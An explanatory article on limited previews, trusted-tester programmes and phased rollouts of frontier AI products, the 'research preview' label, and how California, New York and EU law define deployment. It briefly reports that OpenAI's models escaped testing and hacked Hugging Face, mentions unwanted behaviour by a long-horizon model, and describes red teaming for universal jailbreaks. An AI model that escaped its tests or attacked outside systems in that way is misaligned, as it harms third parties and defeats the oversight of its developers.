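# Limited previews, trusted testers and phased rollouts of frontier AI products

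## What a limited preview is and why developers use one

A limited preview is a period in which only selected people or organisations can use a new AI product. It comes after the developer's internal testing and before general availability, when anyone eligible can sign up or buy access without the developer selecting them. Companies have run previews of chatbots, image and video generators, voice-cloning tools, agents that operate a computer for their user, and the language models underneath most of these. Software firms ran closed "beta" tests long before that, but AI developers have an extra reason to limit early access, because nobody can predict everything a general-purpose model will do once people outside the company start using it.

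A developer running a preview decides whom to admit, what those people may do, how long the phase lasts, and what must be true before access widens. These decisions are independent. A developer can open a chatbot to a million people and have it refuse most sensitive requests, or let forty companies use a model with hardly any restrictions. A condition for widening access that the developer fixes in advance is called an exit criterion, and this is the easiest of the four decisions to leave vague. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the company's rules for severe risks, prohibits deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That is a real condition, but the phrase alone doesn't give outsiders anything to measure.

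The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes staged deployment, user verification and tiered access as "access controls", meaning rules about who can use a model, which capabilities they get and how the model can interact with other systems. These rules work best while the model runs on servers the developer controls, because the developer can still narrow access after widening it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them.

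### Forms of preview

In a closed test, the developer picks the participants and usually keeps the product out of public view. An invitation launch is public, but new users need an invitation from the company or sometimes from an existing user. With a waitlist, people sign up and the developer admits them in batches, so the developer can adjust the pace from day to day.

Other forms open the product to a whole category of people at once. A country-by-country launch makes it available in some countries before others, often because their laws differ. A percentage rollout switches the product on for a random share of existing users, perhaps 1% and then 5%. Because these users are chosen at random, the developer can compare them with everyone else more cleanly than the other forms allow. A paid-tier-first launch starts with subscribers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, took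 roughly this route. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get it that day and other paying customers later.

A trusted access programme is a standing scheme that gives verified users capabilities the general public does not get. It can outlast the preview. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI released Astra first to members of such a programme. It kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, the people or organisations it had picked or vetted, while preparing to open the rest to paying plans within days. A phased rollout is any release that widens step by step, whether by user group, country, subscription plan or permitted use.

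### Red teaming, safety classifiers and system cards

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. People do it, and increasingly other AI systems do too. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated red teaming before its June 2026 preview of the GPT-5.6 models, about what 80 of the reference chips could do in a year. The automated testing looked for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Outside experts also attacked the models by hand and were due to continue during the preview. Ordinary preview users run into different faults from red teamers because they are trying to get work done rather than break the product.

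A safety classifier is a separate AI system that flags or blocks suspected misuse. In the GPT-5.6 design, classifiers check the model's output as it appears. In higher-risk cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and the user never sees text that the larger model classifies as disallowed. Classifiers sometimes miss misuse and sometimes flag legitimate requests. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, and OpenAI warned preview users that some legitimate security work would be delayed or refused.

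Developers report their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards in a system card. For example, the summary in OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A card published at the start of a preview gives readers a baseline for judging later findings. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe adoption of such documents as uneven and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

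### Why developers limit access

Developers use limited previews partly to see how people misuse a product, and where it breaks, while few people are exposed. They may also need to limit demand, since every answer uses chip time and a popular launch can exhaust the supply. A company may also be waiting for legal clearance, which in practice ranges from a regulator's formal approval to a government's informal request. With models that are good at finding security flaws, developers also talk about giving the people who maintain and protect software time to repair it before attackers have an equally good tool. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls this the "defender's window" and describes the advantage as "potentially temporary". Publicity is another motive, because a product that few people can have makes news.

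Developers often have several of these motives at once. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the US government's request, used it to check whether safeguards got in the way of legitimate users, and held back a faster version because it lacked capacity. A company's stated reason is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than its conduct, especially whom it admits and what ends the preview.

| Motive | Whom the developer would admit | What would end the phase |
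|---|---|---|
| Learning about misuse and faults | A varied group, including people likely to push the limits | Fixes, and failure rates below a level chosen beforehand |
| Computing capacity | Almost anyone, in numbers that match the supply of chips | New hardware or a cheaper version, with the safeguards unchanged |
| Legal clearance | People in places where the legal position is settled | A decision by a regulator or government |
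| Head start for defenders | Those who maintain or protect widely used software | Repairs to the flaws that the model helped to find |
| Publicity | Journalists, well-known firms, people with large followings | A date chosen for attention, such as a rival's launch |

The last column is more informative than the middle one, because the same participant can serve several purposes. A large security company, for example, is a defender whose name also looks good in an announcement. The end of a phase leaves evidence that outsiders can check, such as a list of changes, a regulator's letter or the arrival of new servers. The best evidence is an exit criterion that the developer published before the preview began.

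The Astra rollout shows the limits of such evidence. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI was starting with businesses, which fits the idea of letting them deal with their vulnerabilities first. But a gap of days leaves little time to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. The longer restriction on the strongest cyber abilities is much better evidence of a head start. Ruberry also reported that OpenAI presented the model as better than anything from Anthropic. This fits a publicity motive, but companies make the same boast about products that anyone can buy, so it is weak evidence of why access was narrow.

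### The argument over iterative deployment

The learning motive is part of a broader policy called iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and often to learn from real use. The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in partial form in 2019 and in full only months later (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI began offering its models to outside developers in June 2020, starting with GPT-3. It restricted GPT-3's uses at first, and later did the same with the image generator DALL·E 2. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, OpenAI wrote that deployment had enriched its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It also reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The second finding matters more, because tests designed around the misuse a company expects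 will tend to miss the rest.

The fullest version of the case is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared by early March 2025. OpenAI used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case the only way to practice for it would be to treat today's weak systems with extreme caution. It now expects a series of steps. If each system resembles the one before, it argues, a developer can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the one people are using now, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt. The safety argument is weaker if a new model is very different from its predecessor, since the lessons may not carry over. The company allowed for this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and said that it might limit riskier systems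 to trusted users.

OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, replied that GPT-2's gradual release had already been iterative deployment in spirit, and a sensible response to what people knew at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved some way towards that view. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He added that iterative deployment was not meant as OpenAI's only safety strategy.

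OpenAI most recently defended the policy by name on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited use inside the company, a model built for very long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." This is good evidence for limited, closely watched use, but much weaker evidence that a product has to reach the public before its maker can learn from it, because OpenAI's own staff found these failures.

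Since then the emphasis has shifted. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" and that the company would slow or stop deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

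The first big objection is that the public becomes the test population. ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' policies, observes that OpenAI's users are "by design" part of how the company finds safety problems. It adds that OpenAI's account of iterative deployment does not specify what a system must pass before its first release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that learning after the fact can keep up: "We will inevitably respond too late." The reasoning is that learning from failure works only if people notice the first serious failure and can recover from it.

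OpenAI replies that deployment supplements testing rather than replacing it, and that access should start narrow and widen only after fixes. A limited preview is the most direct answer to the objection, since it shrinks the test population to people who have mostly chosen to take part. It does less to protect bystanders who never agreed to take part, such as people whose faces appear in fake videos or whose hospital loses its records in an attack. The *Preparedness Framework* supplies the sort of threshold that ConductAtlas found missing, but OpenAI both writes the threshold and judges whether a model has met it. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Lehane concedes much of this, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and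 asks Congress for mandatory requirements.

The other objection is about competitors. A successful release proves that something is possible and that people will pay for it. Rivals then move money towards it and may cut testing short to catch up, so a policy meant to give society more time can end up giving it less. Lehane's essay suggests two answers. One is that advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories" whatever any single company does. That is probably true, but the objection is about how soon they spread. The other is shared standards, including agreement on when development should slow or stop, and OpenAI says it will work on voluntary ones with other laboratories. This is the better answer, though it implies that no company can solve the problem through its own release policy.

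Limiting the preview does little to help here, because rivals can learn a good deal from the announcement alone. When OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, it also published test results, including a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark.

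## Deciding what to call the phase: the "research preview" label

Since late 2022, developers have commonly called their previews "research previews". They use the phrase for a product that they present as unfinished and release partly to learn from how people use it. Users can reasonably infer that the product will make mistakes and may change or disappear, but not how many people have access or whether the safety tests are finished, because no common standard defines the phrase. The label also commits the developer to little, because firm duties come from contracts, the company's own safety policy and the law, and these depend on other words, such as "deploy".

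### ChatGPT, a preview open to everyone

OpenAI opened ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to anyone in a supported country who created an account. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it hoped to get users' feedback and learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and that use would be free "during the research preview". The post gave no end date or condition for ending the phase.

OpenAI expected a small audience. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) quoted press reporting that some employees had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached a million within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS later estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. This conflicts with the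 stated purpose of learning from the product's failures, which requires the people who study failures to be ready.

ChatGPT was open to the general public from the first day, so it was not a limited preview in the sense used here. OpenAI did limit what the chatbot would answer and, at busy times, how many people could use it at once. Its rivals were more cautious about access. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time that DeepMind had decided against releasing its own chatbot, Sparrow, while Google was letting people try its LaMDA model in a test environment.

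A label can lower users' expectations, but it doesn't reduce the number of people exposed to a fault. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and a million users each hold one conversation, about ten of them will encounter it. A warning that the product is experimental may help those ten people, but not anyone they pass the error on to.

OpenAI started selling a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February 2023, while the free version still carried the words "Free Research Preview". OpenAI later removed the label, but it had never published a condition for doing so.

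### How later products used the label

OpenAI and Anthropic have since used the "research preview" label for very different kinds of access. OpenAI applied it in January 2025 to Operator, its web-browsing agent. The table covers five later products from the two companies.

| Product and start of preview | First users | Payment | What became of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, February 2025 | Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan and paying developers, with cheaper plans following within weeks | Subscription or charge per use | Never dropped for developers, who lost access in July 2025 |
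| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, February 2025 | Individual developers with an Anthropic account | Charge per use | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Codex, OpenAI's cloud coding agent, May 2025 | Subscribers to the top individual plan and business plans, then the cheaper Plus plan in June | Subscription, at first with no extra charge | Dropped in October 2025 |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, January 2026 | Mac users on the most expensive individual plan, then the cheaper Pro plan within days | Subscription | Dropped in April 2026 |
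| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Charge per use, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic | A successor replaced the model |

All of these products cost money, so "research" no longer suggests a free trial. The label was most useful to customers for GPT-4.5. OpenAI warned at launch that the model was expensive to run and that it might stop offering it to developers, which it did a few months later. Altman also said that the company had run out of chips, which explains the staggered start better than any research plan does.

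Claude Code had a more conventional preview. Anthropic's announcement, reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), called it a "limited research preview". Anthropic made it generally available 87 days later, at a launch event on 22 May that Willison (2025) covered in *Live blog*. Anthropic's *Claude 4* cited "extensive positive feedback" from the preview. Such feedback is good evidence of demand but weak evidence that the agent is safe to run on someone's files, because users who like a tool may not notice the rare times it does damage.

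Anthropic called the Mythos Preview phase a "gated research preview", and the added word "gated" is the informative part. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said that access through Amazon's cloud service was limited to an initial allow-list of organisations, which AWS account teams would contact directly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the programme that supplied the model, named 11 outside launch partners and mentioned more than 40 other organisations. The model never became generally available. According to the model directory LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded it on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic planned to retire the older model.

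### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google preferred the word "experimental". It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, under that label on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers got it first, and within a week Google had opened it to free users of the Gemini app. Google had not yet published a model card (its name for a system card).

Critics objected that Google had launched a product to the public and used a label to delay the reporting it had promised. In 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public releases. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include being open about how companies assess severe risks.

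Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for the Gemini models, told TechCrunch in early April that an experimental release was a way to put a model out in limited form, collect feedback and improve it before the full launch. Doshi said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google in fact published a short card in mid-April, two months before general availability. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, called it sparse and complained that it had arrived weeks after the public got the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

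A developer can put a date and version number on a model card and revise it later, although Google was right that a card for a model that is still changing soon goes out of date. Once free users had the model, the release was no longer limited in any way that mattered to them, and they most needed the card during the weeks when they had the model without it.

### Beta clauses and company policies

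In contracts, the label mostly moves risk from the developer to the customer. Under its service terms, OpenAI offers alpha, preview, early-access and beta products "as-is", with no warranty that they will work without interruption or ever become generally available. It also excludes them from its promises to cover legal claims against customers. Google Cloud has similar terms for products that are not yet generally available. Consumer law may override parts of such clauses, and they don't bind people outside the contract, such as someone whose data an agent leaks.

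A company's obligations under its own safety policy can also depend on what it calls a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those it had already reported on. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, but several launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. An April 2026 post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argued that the delay was probably a breach. It inferred from the system card that Anthropic treated the model as publicly deployed on 7 April, although only selected organisations could use it. The post found no principled reason to count access for 40 more organisations as public deployment but not the launch partners' earlier access.

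It is uncertain whether Anthropic breached its policy, because it could answer that a private trial with a few companies isn't public in any ordinary sense. There is a much stronger case that the policy should have defined "public", since without a definition Anthropic alone decided when its duty began. The post proposed counting any deployment outside the company, a rule that outsiders could check.

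### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, does define "deploy". The law covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements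 by publishing the information in a system card.

The definition has no minimum number of users and no exemption for previews, so one outside company using the model for its own work is enough to meet it. A release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now need a report on its first day if the model was over the computing threshold.

One important exception is that giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" is not deployment. This clearly covers a contractor hired to attack a model, but it does not cover a bank that uses a preview to look for flaws in its own software, even if the bank reports back. Trusted testers who do their ordinary work with a model and fill in a weekly questionnaire are harder to classify, because the statute has no test for "primary purpose" and doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the tester's counts. A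 developer could even point to a launch post like ChatGPT's and argue that it opened the product to everyone in order to evaluate it. That argument looks weak, since most of the public would be using the product for their own tasks, but the text doesn't expressly rule it out.

Some duties apply whether or not the developer has deployed the model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and most faults found in a preview would be well below that threshold. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper (2026) pointed out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state receives the summaries without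 the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) added in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law doesn't specify what information about internal use developers should disclose.

These gaps matter because serious harm can come before any release. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on implementing the law, listed how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be among the choices California faces.

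New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definition of "deploy" and its exception for evaluation. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also bars large developers from seeking to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, so a company building its model there must file one before any preview starts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

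### Placing on the market in the European Union

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which means "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free research preview gets no special treatment. The definition also sets no minimum number of customers, so a paid, gated preview for a single European firm would probably count. Leaving EU countries out of the first phase is a better way to postpone the duties than changing the label.

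Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concluded that this exemption and a separate one for scientific research exclude some internal use but hardly support excluding all of it. A company that runs an unfinished product across its own offices may therefore already have duties under the Act.

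The same article adds that "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act treats such testing separately, as a temporary trial of a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. The trial doesn't count as placing the system on the market if the developer meets certain conditions. It can take place inside a "regulatory sandbox", a test scheme supervised by a regulator. Developers of high-risk systems can also test outside a sandbox if the national authority approves a test plan and participants give informed consent. These trials can last up to six months, and the developer can extend them by six more. This route suits a recruitment tool much better than a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users, few of whom have consented to a particular trial.

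### Questions to ask about a "research preview"

- Can anyone sign up? If so, it is a public release, and the usual expectations about safety documents should apply.
- Has the developer published a system card, and does it describe the version people are using now? A card for an earlier version may miss changes made during the preview.
- Does the developer's safety policy define the event that triggers its promises? Words such as "public", "release" and "general availability" can each produce a different date.
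- If the developer relies on an exception for evaluation, what are the participants evaluating, and who reads their findings?
- What does the customer give up? The beta clause should show whether the developer can withdraw the product without notice and who pays if it causes a loss.
- What will end the preview, and did the developer publish the answer at the start?

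## Choosing who gets access first

The first people a developer admits to a preview largely determine which faults it hears about. A professional attacker will type things that ordinary customers never would, while an enthusiast may use the product for hours a day and forgive most of its mistakes. If the first users differ systematically from later ones, their experience gives a misleading picture of how the launch will go. This is selection bias, and admitting more people of the same kind doesn't correct it.

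### What different groups find

| First users | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Bugs, and odd behaviour that takes inside knowledge to recognise | Trouble that newcomers have, and needs that few employees share |
| Hired red teamers | Ways around safeguards, and harms in their own fields | How often ordinary users meet those faults, and what strict safeguards cost them |
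| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities, measured the same way across companies | Faults that appear only in the finished product or after weeks of use |
| Business partners | Whether the product works with real data and real deadlines | Misuse by strangers, and uses outside the partner's trade |
| Well-known users | Impressive abilities and embarrassing failures, quickly | Dull, repeated tasks |
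| People on a waitlist | A wide range of uses, including ones nobody planned | People who don't follow AI news |
| Paying subscribers | Faults in sustained work, and whether the product is worth its price | Children, people who can't afford it, and abusers who avoid leaving payment details |
| Volunteers who opt in | Problems with everyday tasks over a long period | Reactions of people who never asked for the feature |
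| People in certain countries | Nearly everything a whole public does, including abuse | Other languages, laws and customs |

Outside evaluators are the easiest group to compare across products. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Those tests let it describe trends across the industry, but an evaluator running prepared tasks doesn't see how customers use the product day to day.

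Partners and well-known users see more of how a product works in ordinary use, but they have reasons to slant their reports. A partner may want early access to the next model, so it has little to gain from public criticism. Someone with a large following benefits from posting a striking clip, whether it shows the product succeeding or failing. Developers can correct for some of this bias by reading usage logs, with the testers' consent, as well as asking for opinions.

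If a developer admits people from a waitlist in the order they signed up, the first batch will consist largely of people who heard the news within hours. Drawing names at random gives a fair sample of the list, but not of the public. Requiring payment can deter abuse because it costs users money and leaves a record, so a low rate of abuse among subscribers is weak evidence of how much there will be when the product becomes free.

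### GPT-4 with vision and its blind testers

In the Be My Eyes app, sighted volunteers describe what a blind person's phone camera shows. In 2023 the app added a feature that sent photos to GPT-4 with vision, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images. Be My Eyes employees tried it first. AppleVis' *Be My Eyes Unveils New Virtual Volunteer With Advanced Visual Recognition Capabilities* described their feedback as overwhelmingly positive and mentioned one user who had used it to find their way through a railway system. The organisation also opened a waitlist, and The Decoder reported that the pace of the wider rollout would depend on what early testers thought. One of them, Lucy Edwards, was already showing the app on YouTube.

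OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) put the total at over 19,000 by 25 September. Be My Eyes later opened the beta to all iPhone users and began extending it to Android users on 4 December.

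Testers reported that the model made basic errors and sometimes stated them confidently. One said it had described a menu item that wasn't on the menu. OpenAI wrote that errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the test, and that testers saw improvements in reading text and in the depth of descriptions. It gave no error rates, and part of the change may have come from testers learning to take better photos and ask better questions. Blind testers know which descriptions they need, but they may have no way to notice a wrong one unless something else contradicts it. Sighted people checking a sample of the same photos would catch errors that the testers couldn't.

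The most useful finding was that testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, both their own and those of people they met, which the app restricted. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI was wary of allowing this because of privacy law and the risk of biased descriptions. It decided to design a way for the app to describe people's features without naming them, and hoped one day to let blind users identify people too. Testing with red teamers alone would have shown OpenAI the harm that describing faces could do, but not what blind people would lose if the app refused.

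OpenAI also gave more than a thousand testers access over three months in what it called a developer alpha. It analysed samples of their traffic from July and August rather than relying on what they chose to report. It looked for attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. In a fifth of the sampled prompts, users asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including questions such as "who is this?". When OpenAI looked more closely, it found requests for diagnoses and treatment, and several privacy problems. Logs can show risky requests that users see nothing wrong with and would never report, but not whether the user acted on the answer.

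Outside red teamers with medical training got inconsistent readings of the same scan, including errors about which side of the body an image showed. Others found that early versions produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester showed the model several state flags and asked where to move, the model favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI used examples from this work to train the model to refuse to draw conclusions about people that an image couldn't support.

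At launch, the model refused to identify people from photos, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or guess at things like personality. OpenAI measured a refusal rate above 98% for identification requests in its own tests. It also said the model was unfit for any medical function. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the feature to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross a street, and let them switch to a human volunteer. Early access therefore shaped the launch, but it produced no published figure for how often the model was still wrong.

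### AI Overviews and a year of volunteers

Google tested AI-written search answers for longer, yet the public found embarrassing faults within days of the launch. Google introduced the feature in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people could switch on through its Search Labs programme. In May 2024 it renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week, and that Google expected more than a billion users by the end of the year.

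One answer suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advice that PPC Land traced to an old forum post. Another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" by drawing on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, replied on 30 May in Google's post *AI Overviews*. She wrote that Google had used red teaming, samples of typical queries and tests on a share of real search traffic, but that no test could fully stand in for millions of people typing in searches Google had not seen before.

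This explains the rocks answer well. According to Google, practically nobody had asked that question before screenshots of the answer spread, so even a perfectly random sample of users would probably have missed it. The question became popular only after the launch, when people began trying to make the feature fail and sharing the results rewarded them for it. There was also little serious writing on the subject for the system to find. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake.

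The explanation works less well for the glue answer. Keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary problem, and the system treated a forum joke as advice. A red teamer looking for questions whose top sources were jokes could have found both faults before the launch. Volunteers might have found them too, but people who turn on an experiment expect odd results and may laugh at a bad answer without reporting it. Google's post included no figures from the trial, so outsiders can't tell whether volunteers missed such errors or Google failed to act on their reports.

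Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and of content written by forum users, and stopped showing the feature for some kinds of query where it had proved less helpful. Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene and similar material, but not false answers, which were the main complaint. Google said only that the feature was about as accurate as its older "featured snippets", which display an extract from a web page.

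The product may also have changed after the trial. 9to5Google (2024) observed at launch that the AI answers seemed to appear less often than before. If so, the volunteers' satisfaction and complaints were partly about a different product. A developer that changes how often a feature appears needs to test the final version, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

### Launching in some countries first

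A developer that launches in selected countries usually gets a more typical mix of users than it would by invitation, but it learns much less about the countries it leaves out. Developers often leave countries out for legal reasons, as Google did with Bard, its chatbot before Gemini.

Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023) reported that Bard reached about 180 countries before it reached the European Union. Google attributed the delay to uncertainty about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises it. In May 2023 Google told the commission that it planned to launch in June, and the commission sent detailed questions. Silicon Republic quoted a deputy commissioner as saying that the regulator hadn't seen a data protection impact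 assessment, which sets out the risks of an organisation's use of personal data. Google postponed the launch.

Bard opened in the EU on 13 July. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Google had by then added clearer notices about how it used and stored data and let users opt out of human review of their conversations. Google also agreed to send the commission a report after three months. CPO Magazine noted that regulators had reportedly received the impact assessment but the public couldn't read it. The regulator's intervention thus mainly gave users more information and control.

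The commission's review didn't settle whether Google had built the system lawfully or test whether Bard's answers were true. The commission later opened an inquiry into whether PaLM 2, the model underneath Bard, had complied with the GDPR, as GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* reported. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* described a different kind of test, in which the evaluator Aithos placed 12 advanced models in simulated jobs where completing the task could break EU law. The models complied in between 7% and 54% of cases. The scenarios deliberately created conflicts, so the rates don't show how often models break the law in ordinary use, but they do show a kind of fault that a review of privacy notices wouldn't find.

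Delays like Bard's affect a minority of releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's EU figure was about 26%. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater obstacles than text products.

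CEPA reported that some European policymakers suspect companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI worked from public sources, which can't fully reveal a company's motives, but two of its findings fit legal caution somewhat better than political pressure. Delays generally became rarer over time, which may partly reflect clearer guidance from regulators. And when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus for 71 days in the EU, software developers there got the model at the same time as Americans. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asked policymakers to weigh such delays when they design rules. His request is reasonable, but a count of delays leaves out the benefits of regulation to Europeans, such as the changes to Bard.

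By 2026, US government restrictions could also limit access. GovAI found that the companies had not delayed or withheld any publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of that year, but pointed to US export controls as a possibly greater barrier. In June, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off all access to two models because it couldn't reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. A developer can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship.

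### Ernie Bot and approval before launch

China requires official clearance before a chatbot opens to the public. Baidu, the country's largest search company, announced Ernie Bot in March 2023 and at first admitted only people with invitation codes. New rules took effect on 15 August, and Baidu, one of the first companies to receive approval, opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August. DW's *China* (2023) reported that the guidelines required such apps to "adhere to the core values of socialism". Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the opening would bring in "massive" feedback, which the company could therefore collect only after approval.

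The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, details what this kind of clearance now tests. It lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its reference method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, judged on the model's raw output before any filtering. The method also includes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a developer can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

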